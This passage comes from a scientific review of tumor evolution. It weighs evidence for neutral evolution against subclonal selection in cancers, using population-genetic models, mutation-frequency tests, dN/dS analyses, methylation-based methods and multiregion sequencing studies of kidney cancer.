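The derivation treats growth as smooth, but real cells divide and die at random. *Population genetics of neutral mutations in exponentially growing cancer cell populations* (2013) instead models growth as a random branching process, and the average number of mutations still follows the 1/f law. An individual tumor can depart from this average, particularly when the counted mutations arose among few cells.

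### How selection changes the frequencies

Tung and Durrett modeled a founding clone whose cells repeatedly gain drivers that raise their net growth rate from λ0 to λ1. Each driver starts a separate family of fast-growing cells. The number of families that make up more than a fraction f of the fast-growing population falls roughly as 1/f^α, where α = λ0/λ1. If the driver doubles the growth rate, α is 0.5. When f is small, halving it then multiplies the number of families by about 1.4, compared with 2 under the 1/f law.

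The difference arises because the founding clone produces new families more slowly than the existing ones grow. The earliest families get so far ahead that later ones remain relatively small. Ahmed and colleagues found the same exponent among small clones. With a doubled growth rate, clones of at least 400 cells are about half as common as clones of at least 100. The team proposes a way to estimate a driver's advantage from such counts, but their model allows each cell only one driver and ignores the cell's location.

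Tung and Durrett conclude that, with enough data, researchers could distinguish this kind of selection from neutral evolution. Thomas McDonald, Shaon Chakrabarti and Franziska Michor had reported simulations in which selection produced a 1/f pattern. Tung and Durrett object that those simulations compensated for their short duration with very high driver mutation rates: 0.1 in those that stopped at 1,000 cells and 0.03 in those that stopped at a million. Tung and Durrett's analysis does not deal with sequencing errors or unrepresentative samples, so it shows only that the two processes differ in principle.

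### Clonal interference

In the 1930s the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller pointed out that asexual organisms cannot combine two useful mutations that arise in different individuals. One lineage has to gain both mutations itself, and until then the two lineages compete. The same is true of tumor cells, which also reproduce asexually.

Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski developed a mathematical theory of this competition in 1998, drawing on experiments with bacteria, and named it clonal interference. They predicted that adaptation would speed up by less and less as the supply of useful mutations grew, because many of these mutations would be lost to competitors, and that the surviving mutations would tend to be those with large benefits. In a 2013 study, Gregory Lang, Michael Desai and colleagues followed 40 yeast populations for about 1,000 generations by repeated sequencing. Groups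 of mutations often rose together in one lineage, and lineages that had been spreading often declined when a fitter one appeared.

A short calculation shows why population size matters so much. Suppose that a population stays at N cells and that each division produces a driver with probability u. If the driver raises the division rate by a small fraction s, its lineage survives with probability of about s, by the formula given earlier. It then needs about ln(N)/s generations to reach half the population. In that time, N × u new drivers arise per generation, and a fraction s of them survive. The number of surviving competitors is therefore about

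N × u × ln(N)

The advantage s cancels out because stronger drivers spread faster, which leaves less time for competitors to arise, but each competitor is also more likely to survive. If u is one in 100,000, a population of a million cells will produce about 140 competitors during a single sweep. A population of 1,000 will produce 0.07, so most sweeps will finish without a competitor. Successive sweeps are therefore plausible in a tiny tumor, but a large one should contain several driver lineages at once.

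This calculation assumes that cells compete for a fixed number of places. In the simplest models of a growing tumor, each clone expands at its own rate whether or not others are present, so a rival reduces a clone's share of the tumor but does not slow its growth. These models also leave out the ways subclones help or harm one another, which researchers have studied by mixing subclones in experiments.

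### The load of harmful passengers

Many models assume that passengers don't affect growth. In work published in 2013 and 2014, Christopher McFarland and colleagues used simulations to examine what happens if some are slightly harmful. They found that such passengers can accumulate because each does too little damage for selection to remove it efficiently. A harmful passenger can also spread with a driver in the same cell, as long as the driver's benefit outweighs the harm.

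If a driver mutation raises fitness by 10% and each harmful passenger lowers it by 0.1%, a hundred passengers cancel out one driver. Whether the population progresses depends on its size, because more cells produce more drivers, while passengers build up in each cell at about the same rate.

Suppose that driver mutations arise in one division in 100,000 and each adds 10% to fitness. About 10% of their lineages survive, so the average fitness gain per generation in a population of N cells is roughly N × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.1. If harmful passenger mutations arise in 5% of divisions and each lowers fitness by 0.1%, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.001. Gain and loss balance at 500 cells. A smaller population tends to decline, and a larger one tends to progress.

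McFarland and colleagues found a critical size of this kind in their model, as well as a critical mutation rate above which passengers do damage faster than drivers can offset it and the population collapses. The thresholds depend on how much each passenger reduces fitness, which is hard to measure. The model implies that the many passengers in a tumor may be harmful even if selection has not removed them.

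### Growth at the edge of a tumor

In the models so far, a fit cell can compete with every other cell or multiply without running out of room. In a solid tumor, its neighbors may keep it from dividing. Researchers often represent this with a grid on which a cell can divide only if a neighboring site is empty. Cells at the edge then produce most of the new cells, although in a solid ball of a billion cells only about one in 200 is in the outermost layer.

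A cell at the edge of a tumor can leave many descendants because of its position rather than its genes. *State-dependent evolutionary models reveal modes of solid tumour growth* reports simulations in which lineages near the edge had higher average division rates than those near the center, even though all cells followed the same division rule. A neutral mutation at the edge can spread outward as the tumor grows, while a driver mutation deep inside has no room to spread.

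In *Spatial model predicts dispersal and cell turnover cause reduced intra-tumor heterogeneity* (2015), Waclaw, Bozic and colleagues simulated tumors of up to a billion cells on a three-dimensional grid. The more empty sites a cell had around it, the faster it divided. Cells could also die, leaving room for others, and a few moved a short distance and started new balls of cells. A tumor took eight years to grow from one cell to a billion without this movement, but less than two with it, because each new ball had its own growing surface.

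When all mutations were neutral, related cells formed cone-shaped sectors pointing outward. When drivers with a 1% advantage could arise, the tumor became much more uniform, and after five years virtually all its cells shared at least one new driver. The 1% refers to a reduction in the death rate, which explains the apparent conflict with the takeover calculation. In the model of a primary tumor, a founding cell with one such driver and plenty of room has a death rate equal to 99% of its division rate. A second driver lowers this to about 98%, which nearly doubles net growth.

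The drivers could spread through the interior only because cells died there and made room. In another version of the model, cells divided and died only at the surface. Drivers then stayed in their sectors, and a 1% advantage did not change the number of common mutations.

The researchers also compared the edge and center of ten small kidney and liver tumors. The proportion of dividing cells was 1.25 to 6 times as high at the edge as in the center, so growth was faster at the edge but had not stopped in the center. These tumors fell between even growth and growth confined to the surface. Ten tumors of two types are too few to show where most cancers lie in that range.

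### Four tissue structures with the same mutations

Many tumors consist of glands, which are small pouches or tubes of cells. *A seven‐step guide to spatial, agent‐based modelling of tumour evolution* describes a common way to represent them on a grid. Each site holds a local group of cells, called a deme, rather than a single cell. Cells compete within a deme and can spread by invading a neighboring deme, or the whole deme can split in two.

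*Spatial structure governs the mode of tumour evolution* (Noble, Burri and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to compare four tissue structures. In all four, driver mutations arose in one division in 100,000 and raised the division rate by an average of 10%. The researchers adjusted the rate at which cells or glands spread so that each tumor took about the same time to reach a million cells. They ran 100 simulations of each structure and repeated the comparison with other settings.

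| Structure of the simulated tumor | Usual result | Share with this result, original settings | Average share, varied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely mixing cells, as in leukemia | Selective sweeps | 99% | 83% |
| Large glands that split in two | Many branches, with different drivers even in neighboring glands | 98% | 39% |
| Smaller glands whose cells invade nearby tissue | A few large branches | 94% | 62% |
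| No glands, with growth only at the edge | Nearly neutral evolution | 99% | 85% |

In the mixed population, a fit cell's descendants could displace cells anywhere in the tumor. When glands grew only by splitting, a driver could take over its own gland but not enter neighboring ones. Where cells could invade neighboring glands, driver lineages spread widely until they met other spreading lineages, and clonal interference kept any one of them from taking over. In the tumor that grew only at its edge, a lineage's position usually mattered more than its fitness.

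How fast the tumor expanded also mattered. When Noble and colleagues let the invading glandular tumor grow into empty space, it expanded faster than fitter clones could spread within it, and many small branches survived. When the tumor had to displace normal cells, it expanded more slowly, and some driver mutations had time to become common.

The last column of the table shows that structure alone does not determine the outcome. With other plausible mutation rates, driver effects or gland sizes, more than half of the tumors with splitting glands fell outside the highly branched category. The simulations still show that identical drivers can produce very different family trees. *SMITH* reports a similar result from another spatial model, in which changing only how tightly cells were confined, with mutation and fitness settings fixed, produced several of the familiar patterns.

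Noble and colleagues compared their simulations with 35 tumors from six sequencing studies of solid cancers, using the average number of drivers per cell and a measure of clonal diversity. The diversity measure is the number of equally large clones that would be as diverse as the actual ones. It is 2.9 for the hypothetical branched tumor described earlier, with clones of 40%, 35% and 25%. The invading glandular model matched the real tumors best, and the match improved when the researchers removed rare mutations that sequencing would have missed.

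However, two summary numbers are not enough to identify the cause. Volpatto, Contaldo and colleagues (2026), in *A new cancer progression model*, argue that competition for shared resources can produce equivalent patterns even when cells are not separated in space. In their simulations of well-mixed cells, chance dominates early growth, and selection becomes more important as resources run short. These simulations show that resource competition could explain the patterns, but not that it does so in the tumors Noble and colleagues examined.

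### Predictions that overlap

A straight line on a graph of M(f) against 1/f fits neutral evolution, but it also fits a tumor whose fittest subclone is still too small to detect. Sud and Houlston (2026), in *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology*, simulated a tumor with three visible subclones at different frequencies, and the line remained almost straight. In another simulation, sequencing the same tumor with fewer reads added noise that hid a previously visible subclone.

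In spatial simulations by Noble and colleagues, neutral tumors did not produce a straight line, so a curved line does not prove selection either. The average line was sometimes straighter when drivers were present. A researcher who compared these tumors with a non-spatial model could mistake neutral evolution for selection, or the reverse.

Different processes can also produce similar family trees. Neutral evolution predicts a tree with many short branches from a common ancestor, but a tumor with many driver mutations that cannot spread beyond their own sectors can produce the same pattern. If one branch is much larger than the others, its founding cell may have been fitter, closer to the tumor's edge, or lucky. Recording where each sample was taken could help identify an effect of the edge, but a single sample of mixed DNA doesn't preserve the cells' positions.

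A completed sweep is even harder to recognize. Once a fitter clone has replaced all the others, its driver is in every cancer cell, just as it would be if the tumor's founding cell had carried it. Tung and Durrett show that new neutral mutations within such a clone again follow the 1/f law. A tumor that went through a sweep years ago can therefore have the same mutation frequencies as one whose founder already had all its drivers, and deeper sequencing of a single sample would not tell them apart.

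## One sample per tumor: mutation frequencies and the test for neutrality

Most sequencing studies have taken only one sample from each tumor, so researchers have had to infer the tumor's history from the frequencies of mutations in that sample. Some look for clusters of mutations with similar frequencies, which may mark subclones, while others compare the whole range of frequencies with the distribution expected under neutral evolution.

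### Subclones as clusters of mutations

When a cell founds a subclone, all the mutations it has collected spread together. If its descendants make up 30% of the cancer cells, each of those mutations has a cancer cell fraction of 0.3, and a histogram of the fractions has a peak at 0.3.

Nik-Zainal, Van Loo and colleagues (2012), in *The Life History of 21 Breast Cancers*, used such peaks to reconstruct how tumors had branched. They sequenced 20 of the tumors to an average of 30 to 40 reads per position and one, PD4120a, to 188. In PD4120a they found 70,690 mutations that change a single DNA letter. Cancer cells made up about 70% of the sample, so a mutation on one of two copies in every cancer cell should have a VAF of 0.35. The main cluster was at that frequency, and three others were at about 0.19, 0.11 and 0.05. Dividing these three by 0.35 gives cancer cell fractions of about 54%, 31%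 and 14%.

The researchers found the clusters with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that estimates the number and sizes of clusters. They tested it on two simulated tumors, one with three subclones and one with 40 subclones spread evenly across all frequencies, and it recovered both patterns.

Part of the family tree could then be deduced. If two mutations are each in more than half of the cancer cells, at least one cell must carry both. The roughly 15,600 mutations in the 54% cluster and the loss of one copy of chromosome 13, which had affected 68% of the cancer cells, must therefore lie on one line of descent. Since more cells had this loss than carried the mutations, the loss must have come first.

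This conclusion could be tested, because cells that had already lost one copy of chromosome 13 could gain new mutations only on the copy they kept. A pair of reads from the same DNA fragment sometimes covers both a mutation and an inherited difference between the two copies, and so reveals which copy carries the mutation. The researchers assigned 756 of the 2,171 mutations on chromosome 13 to a copy this way, and all those in the 54% cluster were on the retained copy. The same method placed the 31% cluster on a separate branch, which had lost copies of several other chromosomes. This branch and the one that lost a copy of chromosome 13 together account for nearly all the cancer cells.

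PD4120a therefore contained real subclones, but their size alone does not show that they were fitter. Nik-Zainal and colleagues found a dominant subclonal lineage with more than half of the cancer cells in every one of the 21 tumors. Even under neutral evolution, one lineage must contain at least half of a tumor's cancer cells, because the most recent common ancestor of those cells had two daughters whose surviving lineages together make up the whole population.

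The number of mutations in the cluster is better evidence. At 100 mutations per division, a lineage would need 156 divisions to collect 15,600. In a neutral tumor, a lineage that makes up half the cells should usually split off at one of the first few divisions in which both daughter cells leave surviving descendants. The founder of the 54% lineage appeared much later, so its descendants probably had an advantage. The argument would be weaker if most new cells died or if the mutations arrived in bursts. A burst is possible here, because PD4120a had an unusual mutational process that produced many changes of one type.

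### A straight line in a third of tumors

In a 2016 study, Marc Williams and his co-authors asked whether explaining the mutation frequencies required subclonal selection. They applied the 1/f law from the previous section to 904 tumors of 14 types. Under this law, M(f), the number of mutations at frequency f or higher, forms a straight line when plotted against 1/f. Many of the tumors were from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American sequencing project, and most of the data came from exomes, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins.

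For each tumor, the researchers took the mutations with VAFs between 0.12 and 0.24 and fitted a straight line to M(f). They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line. Their simulated neutral tumors all had values of at least 0.98, so they used 0.98 as the cutoff. By this criterion, 323 of the 904 tumors (36%) were neutral. They concluded that selection in these tumors had apparently acted only before the cancer began to grow, and that the later mutations were passengers.

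The slope of the line gives the mutation rate per effective division, and the estimates were plausible. For example, colorectal tumors that could not repair certain copying errors had higher rates than other colorectal tumors, and lung cancers had more of the mutations that tobacco smoke causes. These results support using the method to compare mutation rates, but they are weaker evidence of neutrality, since faulty repair would also add mutations to a tumor whose subclones differed in fitness.

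Other researchers soon applied the test. *Punctuated evolution of canonical genomic aberrations in uveal melanoma* reports R² values well above 0.98 for all 12 genomes examined from this eye cancer. The researchers took this as evidence that a few drivers arise early and little selection follows. They used whole genomes because the exomes contained too few mutations to model properly.

R² is a weak basis for this decision. M(f) is a running total, so it can only rise as 1/f increases, and a smooth rising curve over a short range is always fairly close to a straight line. The neutral law predicts that half of the mutations in the window will have frequencies below 0.16. If the mutations were spread evenly across the window, only a third would, but a straight-line fit would still have an R² of about 0.97. Two quite different distributions can therefore fall just on either side of the cutoff,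 where a little noise can reverse the result.

### Copy number and sequencing depth

In a 2017 letter, Javad Noorbakhsh and Jeffrey Chuang objected that models with selection fitted the same data about as well as neutral models did, and that the measured frequencies were too uncertain to distinguish between them. Changes in copy number are one source of this uncertainty. Sud and Houlston report that when Noorbakhsh and colleagues corrected for these changes, far fewer tumors met the criterion for neutrality, especially in cancers with many of them.

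Tarabichi, Martincorena and colleagues (2018), in *Neutral tumor evolution?*, note that 37% of tumors in the dataset had doubled their whole genome. A mutation that arises after the doubling and later reaches every cancer cell has a VAF of only 0.25 in a pure sample and about 0.21 in one with 70% purity, so the analysis counts it as subclonal. A large group of such mutations bends the line and can make a neutral tumor appear to be under selection. Sud and Houlston argue that copy-number changes can also broaden the range of low frequencies, so that a tumor under selection fits the line better.

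Williams, Werner and colleagues (2017) responded to Noorbakhsh and Chuang in *Reply*. Their original study had already included a check on copy number. When they removed mutations in regions with altered copy number from the colon cancer data, the remaining mutations fitted the line about as well as before. They found the same in a set of stomach cancers, although many of those tumors no longer had enough mutations to analyze. The check makes it unlikely that altered regions produced all the straight lines, but it covered only two of the 14 cancer types.

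Low sequencing depth causes a further problem by making VAF measurements imprecise. Sud and Houlston put the typical depth in The Cancer Genome Atlas at 30 to 60 reads per position and recommend more than 100. With 50 reads, a mutation with a true VAF of 0.2 will measure between about 0.09 and 0.31 in 95% of cases. That range is more than 1.5 times as wide as the window used for the test. A subclone whose mutations should form a sharp peak at 0.2 will instead form a low hump that blends into the neutral background.

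Shallow sequencing can also produce the opposite error. In simulations by Williams's team, neutral tumors fitted the line less well when depth fell below 25 reads, because random scatter moved the points off it. More reads reduce both errors but cannot correct a wrong estimate of copy number.

### Selected subclones that fit the line

Tarabichi and colleagues also tested the method on simulated tumors in which they knew whether selection had occurred. They gave one subclone a higher division rate, a higher mutation rate or both, and considered it detectable if it made up 10% to 90% of the tumor. When growth followed a fixed formula, the test correctly rejected neutrality in only about 11% of the simulations.

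The results were no better when cells divided, died and mutated at random. The test classified 53.5% of the tumors with a detectable fitter subclone as neutral. R² scored 0.42 at distinguishing 1,919 of these tumors from 1,919 neutral ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is guessing. Many neutral tumors had crooked lines because chance events among their first few cells had left too many mutations at some frequencies and too few at others.

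Williams's team had reached a more favorable result with their own simulations, in which 10,000 neutral tumors had consistently high R² values. A subclone with a 65% fitness advantage, added to a tumor of 80 cells, produced a visible peak near a VAF of 0.2 and bent the line. But Williams's simulations normally added 100 mutations per division, whereas the random simulations by Tarabichi and colleagues added an average of 16 to the founding clone. Williams's team had also found that a lower mutation rate made the fit worse. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement and suggests that the test is least reliable in exomes, which contain few mutations.

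Failing to detect selection does not prove neutrality, even if the test is reliable. Tung and Durrett list this among the common criticisms of the 2016 study. A high R² may mean only that any selection was too weak, too early or too late for the test to detect. Tarabichi and colleagues add that researchers in ecology and population genetics had proposed similar tests and eventually abandoned the idea that frequencies alone could exclude selection.

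*Reply to ‘Neutral tumor evolution?’* (Heide, Zapata and Williams, 2018) answered Tarabichi and colleagues with further simulations and an analysis of which mutations had changed proteins. Tarabichi and colleagues had also used evidence from protein-changing mutations, which does not depend on the shape of the frequency distribution.

### Counting selected mutations with dN/dS

A mutation in a gene can change the gene's protein or be silent. Selection acts mainly on protein changes, so the number of silent mutations indicates how many protein-changing mutations to expect without selection. The ratio dN/dS compares the rates of the two kinds after correcting for how many opportunities each had to occur. Suppose random mutation produces three protein-changing mutations for every silent one. Without selection, a set of tumors with 100 silent mutations in certain genes should have about 300 protein-changing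 mutations in those genes. If it has 450, dN/dS is 1.5, and selection probably accounts for about 150 of them. A ratio below 1 would indicate that selection had removed harmful mutations.

Tarabichi and colleagues calculated dN/dS for 192 known cancer genes in tumors from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Among the tumors that the 1/f test classified as neutral, subclonal mutations had a ratio significantly above 1. If the researchers correctly separated subclonal mutations from truncal ones, which every cancer cell carries, some subclones in these tumors must have carried drivers. Truncal mutations include the founding drivers, so even a modest number misclassified as subclonal would raise the ratio. The calculation also pools many tumors, so it cannot identify which ones contained selected subclones.

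In 2017 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues analyzed 7,664 tumors of 29 types, in the largest early study of this kind. They estimated that an average tumor carries about four coding mutations under positive selection. The number ranged from less than one in thyroid and testicular cancers to more than ten in colorectal and endometrial cancers. Selection had removed fewer than one coding mutation per tumor. Sud and Houlston cite the study as evidence consistent with neutral evolution, though, because dN/dS was close to 1.

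These findings are compatible because drivers are rare among a tumor's mutations. If a tumor has 100 protein-changing mutations and selection accounts for four of them, the ratio is 100/96, or 1.04. A ratio near 1 across all genes therefore cannot rule out selection strong enough to drive the whole cancer. The estimate of four drivers does not refute neutral evolution either, because it covers the tumor's entire history and all four drivers could have been in the founding cell. To learn whether selection continued after that, researchers have to calculate the ratio for subclonal mutations alone.

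A ratio near 1 also does not show that passenger mutations are harmless, because harmful ones can spread when they share a cell with a driver, as Tilk (2022) describes. One model reproduced the weak signs of selection seen in real tumors when the average passenger lowered fitness by 1% and the average driver raised it by 19%.

### Measuring the advantage of a subclone

Williams and his co-authors replaced the pass-or-fail test with a more informative method in 2018. It simulates many tumors with different numbers of subclones, each with its own starting time and fitness advantage, and keeps the simulations whose mutation frequencies most resemble those of the real sample. The settings that recur among them give a range of plausible values for the fitness advantage. The method is Bayesian, meaning that the researchers begin with a range of possible values and narrow it with data.

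The frequencies contain enough information for this because the number of mutations in a subclone's cluster indicates how many divisions passed before the subclone's founder appeared, and the frequency of the cluster shows how large the subclone became. A subclone that started late and still became large must have grown quickly.

The team applied the method to deeply sequenced breast, stomach, blood, colon and lung cancers, along with some metastases. The selected subclones they detected had arisen early and had an advantage of more than 20%. A simple calculation shows why detectable subclones would tend to have both features. Suppose the original clone has doubled 30 times, to about a billion cells. To match its size, a subclone that began after the fifth doubling must double 30 times while the original clone doubles 25 times, which requires a 20% advantage. A subclone that began after the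 tenth doubling would need a 50% advantage. The same tumors may contain many weaker or later subclones that are too small to detect.

Tarabichi and colleagues welcomed the fitness estimates as an important advance but objected that the team still called tumors "neutral" when a weak test had found no selection. For a tumor without a detectable subclone, the 2018 method can support a claim such as "no large subclone has a strong advantage", which is much narrower than the claim that all its subclones are equally fit.

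### Subclones and the neutral tail

Clustering methods can make the opposite error and find too many subclones. The passenger mutations that accumulate in any growing tumor form a long tail at the low end of the frequency distribution. Sequencing misses the rarest ones, so the observed tail rises toward low frequencies and then drops abruptly, leaving a peak that a clustering program can mistake for a subclone.

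In 2020 Giulio Caravagna and colleagues introduced MOBSTER, a program that models the tail with the power law expected under neutral growth and each clone or subclone with a bell-shaped peak. It then checks whether an additional peak improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The researchers tested it on simulated tumors and on 2,606 whole genomes and reported that it was more accurate than earlier methods.

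In the breast cancer PD4120a, the cluster at a VAF of 0.05 could be partly a neutral tail, because it is the rarest group in the sample. The clusters at 0.11 and 0.19 are harder to explain this way, since the lost chromosomes provide separate evidence for both lineages. Other tumors often lack such evidence, and the number of subclones inferred then depends heavily on the program's assumptions.

MOBSTER allows a sample to have both a neutral tail and a selected subclone, because passenger mutations continue to accumulate inside every subclone. But it can separate a subclone from the tail only if the subclone's mutations form a large and distinct enough cluster. A young subclone with a strong driver may contribute just a few rare mutations, which look like any others in the tail.

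### The evidence from 2,658 whole genomes

In 2021, Stefan Dentro and colleagues published an analysis of 2,658 whole cancer genomes, with results very different from the 2016 estimate. They combined the results of several programs so that the errors of any one would matter less. Of the samples with enough data to search for subclones, 95% contained at least one distinct subclonal expansion. The subclones often lay on separate branches, and subclonal mutations in cancer genes showed positive selection in most cancer types.

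The 95% figure does not mean that selection was acting in 95% of tumors. The researchers identified expansions mainly from clusters of mutation frequencies, and a neutral tail can produce a false cluster. A real cluster may also belong to a lineage that became large by chance. The dN/dS evidence for selection is stronger because mistaking a tail for a subclone would not by itself create an excess of protein-changing mutations in cancer genes. Errors in separating truncal from subclonal mutations would affect both results.

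A large dataset cannot correct errors that recur in every sample. The two camps are also small. Dentro belonged to the working group that co-signed the letter by Tarabichi and colleagues, and Caravagna worked with members of Williams's team. Still, the two sides disagree less than their main figures suggest, because a third of tumors can lack a subclone with a large, detectable advantage even if selected subclones are common across most cancer types. The available data do not establish how many tumors had no subclonal selection.

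### Molecular tags that change over time

In 2025, Calum Gabbutt and colleagues published a method that traces cells' ancestry using DNA methylation instead of mutations. Methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags to certain positions in the genome. At some of these positions, the tags appear and disappear at random over the years, and a cell usually passes its current pattern to its daughters. These patterns therefore provide a record of ancestry that changes much faster than the DNA sequence.

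At each position, a diploid cell has a tag on neither copy, one copy or both. When a single cell founds a tumor, its early descendants all share its pattern, so the average level of tagging at each position in a sample is close to 0, 50% or 100%. Plotted across positions, these levels form three peaks, which random changes gradually blur. The peaks are sharp in a fast-growing young tumor, because its cells had little time to diverge, and broader in an older, slower one. A recently expanded subclone adds further peaks between these three, since its founder's pattern differed somewhat from that of the rest of the tumor.

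The researchers compared these distributions with a model of tumor growth, using about 2,000 samples of lymphoid cancers, which arise from certain immune cells. They estimated each cancer's age and initial growth rate, which varied greatly between types. They found signs of subclonal selection in only a small share of samples.

This supports the view that many tumors contain no large subclone expanding through selection at the time of sampling. It cannot rule out earlier sweeps, because a fitter subclone that has replaced all the others becomes the new common ancestor and restores the three sharp peaks. Such sweeps may be especially common in blood cancers, since they were the usual result when cells mixed freely in the simulations by Noble and colleagues described earlier. The finding may therefore not apply to solid tumors, where crowding can keep a fitter subclone at an intermediate size.

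### A continuum in place of two classes

Sud and Houlston argued in July 2026 that researchers should stop classifying tumors as either neutral or under selection. One part of a tumor may evolve almost neutrally while another is under selection. The balance between neutral evolution and selection can also shift over time, for example when oxygen runs short or immune cells arrive.

They also point out that cells can inherit differences in fitness that are not mutations. In one study they cite, colon stem cells retained a "memory" of chronic inflammation in the way their DNA was packaged. Their descendants inherited this state, which prepared some clones to grow faster once they gained a cancer mutation. Passenger mutations in a lineage that expanded for this reason would still rise in frequency, so sequencing could reveal the expansion, but a search for a driver mutation would not find its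 cause.

A wrong classification could affect treatment. Sud and Houlston warn that a doctor who assumes a tumor is neutral might rely on a single drug against a truncal driver and overlook a resistant subclone. A doctor who wrongly infers strong selection might prescribe a more toxic drug combination with no benefit to the patient. They do not think current methods are good enough to guide either decision.

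A continuum is more realistic than two classes, because differences in fitness can be of any size. But it is hard to test, since almost any tumor would fit somewhere on it. Sud and Houlston call for studies to find out where most cancers lie, but do not give an estimate. To make the idea testable, researchers would need to report how large a fitness advantage they could have detected in each tumor, and how common a subclone would have to be for them to detect it. "Neutral" would then mean that any remaining differences in fitness were too small to matter for a particular prediction.

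### One piece at one moment

All these methods measure mutation frequencies in the sequenced piece of tissue, but the 1/f law describes the whole tumor. Tung and Durrett cite Chung-I Wu and colleagues, who objected that a local sample may not reflect overall frequencies. If the tumor grew outward in sectors, a small piece could come entirely from one sector and appear to have no subclones.

A subclone that makes up 30% of the cancer cells in a sample could have been expanding, shrinking or holding steady when the sample was taken. If the mutation rate was constant, the number of mutations in the subclone's cluster can suggest when it began, but it is harder to infer whether the subclone is now growing or shrinking. Even a good estimate of its past selective advantage may not apply after its surroundings change.

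*Tumour heterogeneity and evolutionary dynamics in colorectal cancer* states that probably only direct observation of how mutations spread within a tumor will settle the dispute over neutrality.

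## Several regions of one tumor: the evidence for branching

In multiregion sequencing, researchers sequence several separate pieces of one tumor and compare their mutations. This recovers some of the information that a single mixed sample loses. In the hypothetical branched tumor described earlier, the frequencies of drivers B and C could not show whether the two mutations were on separate branches. If one piece of that tumor has B without C and another has C without B, then B and C must be on separate branches, unless one lineage later lost a mutation.

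### From a table to a family tree

Suppose a laboratory sequences four regions of a tumor along with the patient's blood. The blood lacks the tumor's mutations, so it marks the root of the tree. The laboratory finds 47 mutations and sorts them into five groups by the regions that carry them.

| Group | Mutations | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
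| W | 10 | yes | yes | no | no |
| X | 8 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Y | 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Z | 4 | no | no | no | yes |

The mutations in group V are in every region, so they go on the trunk. Regions 1 and 2 share group W, and regions 3 and 4 share group X, so the trunk splits into two branches with 10 and 8 mutations. Group Y forms a twig to region 1, and group Z forms a twig to region 4. Each branch's length is its number of mutations, which is proportional to time only if the mutation rate stayed constant.

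With more regions, researchers usually use software to choose the tree. A common rule is maximum parsimony, which selects the tree that needs the fewest changes. In the tree above, each mutation arises once, for a total of 47 changes. A tree that paired region 1 with region 3 and region 2 with region 4 would need every mutation in groups W and X to arise twice, for a total of 65.

The table also rules out a purely linear history. In a linear history, regions can differ during a selective sweep, but the older population's mutations should be a subset of the newer one's. Region 1 has 15 mutations that region 3 lacks, and region 3 has eight that region 1 lacks, so neither population can descend from the other unless it lost many mutations.

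This reasoning assumes that each region contains a single population. Suppose that a third of the cancer cells in region 2 came from the other branch. The table would then show both W and X in region 2, and no tree could fit unless some mutations arose twice or disappeared. If region 1 were also mixed, group X would appear in all four regions and look truncal. Variant allele frequencies can reveal the mixing, because the X mutations would be rarer than the V mutations in the mixed regions.

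### Four patients with kidney cancer

In *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing*, Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues (2012) studied four consecutive patients from a trial of everolimus, a drug that blocks the growth-signaling protein mTOR. All four had clear cell kidney cancer that had spread. They sequenced the exomes of several tumor regions in only two patients. In the other two, they compared chromosome gains and losses and the total amount of DNA per cell.

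The team sampled nine regions of patient 1's kidney tumor, a metastasis in the fat around the kidney and two regions of a metastasis in the chest wall. They also had needle biopsies of the kidney tumor and the chest wall from before treatment. Two of the kidney regions gave almost no usable mutations, which left ten regions. The team found 133 protein-changing mutations in these and discarded five that a second sequencing method failed to confirm. Of the remaining 128 mutations, 40 were ubiquitous (present in every region), 59 were in several regions but not all, and 29 were private to one region.

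The family tree had two main branches, one leading to the metastases and the other to most of the kidney tumor. Region 4 of the kidney tumor fit neatly on neither, because it had some mutations from both. In deeper sequencing, its metastasis-type mutations were more frequent than its kidney-type mutations, so it probably contained at least two subclones. Its cells also had about twice the normal amount of DNA, while the other kidney tumor regions had a normal amount. One part of the chest-wall metastasis also had nearly twice the normal amount, which suggests that its cells came from a population like the one in region 4.

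An average region contained 70 mutations, about 55% of the total. The tumor's apparent biology could also depend on which region a doctor sampled. A mutation that switched mTOR permanently on was present in every analyzed kidney region except region 4, and staining confirmed that the mTOR pathway was more active in regions with the mutation. A test based on the activity of 110 genes placed region 4 and the metastases in a good-prognosis group and the other regions in a poor-prognosis group.

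Patient 2's tumor also branched. The team found 119 mutations in it, and only 37% of the mutations found in the removed kidney were present in every region analyzed there. In patients 3 and 4, chromosome changes differed between regions. Across the four patients, 26 of 30 samples had a unique pattern of chromosome gains and losses.

### Sequencing errors and the effect of the drug

If a laboratory misses a truncal mutation in one region, the mutation will seem to belong to a branch. To find out how often this happened, Gerlinger's team sequenced two regions of patient 1's tumor again, with a median of about 260 reads per position instead of 74. The team found only two mutations that the first round had missed, compared with 139 that it had detected, which gives a miss rate of 1.4%. At that rate, a truncal mutation has about a 13% chance of being missed in at least one of ten regions. A few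 of the 88 non-ubiquitous mutations may therefore be truncal, but missed mutations cannot explain most of them. The team also checked 42 mutations with the older Sanger method and confirmed 37 in the regions where it had first detected them.

The biopsies from before treatment make it unlikely that everolimus produced the differences, either by causing mutations or by killing some subclones and sparing others. Of the 71 mutations in the early kidney biopsy, 67 were still in the kidney tumor after treatment, and 64 of the 66 in the early chest-wall biopsy were still in the metastases. Both main branches therefore existed before the first dose. Samples taken after 6 and 12 weeks of the drug had about as many mutations as the earlier ones, and scans showed no change in tumor size. The drug could still have altered the abundance of smaller subclones.

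### Three mutations in one gene

The protein made by the gene *SETD2* adds a chemical mark to histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. Every region of patient 1's tumor that the team could test had lost one copy of the gene, along with a stretch of chromosome 3. The mutation in the remaining copy varied between regions. The metastases shared a mutation that changes one amino acid in the protein, and most of the kidney tumor shared a small deletion that garbles the rest of the protein. Region 4 had a third mutation, which disrupts the assembly of the gene's messenger RNA, though some of its cells had the deletion. In the regions that the researchers stained for the histone mark, the cancer cells had lost much of it, so the different mutations had much the same effect.

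This is parallel evolution, in which separate subclones of one tumor independently acquire changes in the same gene or pathway. Patient 1's tumor also had separate mutations in the gene *KDM5C* on its two main branches, and patient 2's had two separate mutations in *SETD2* and two in *PTEN*.

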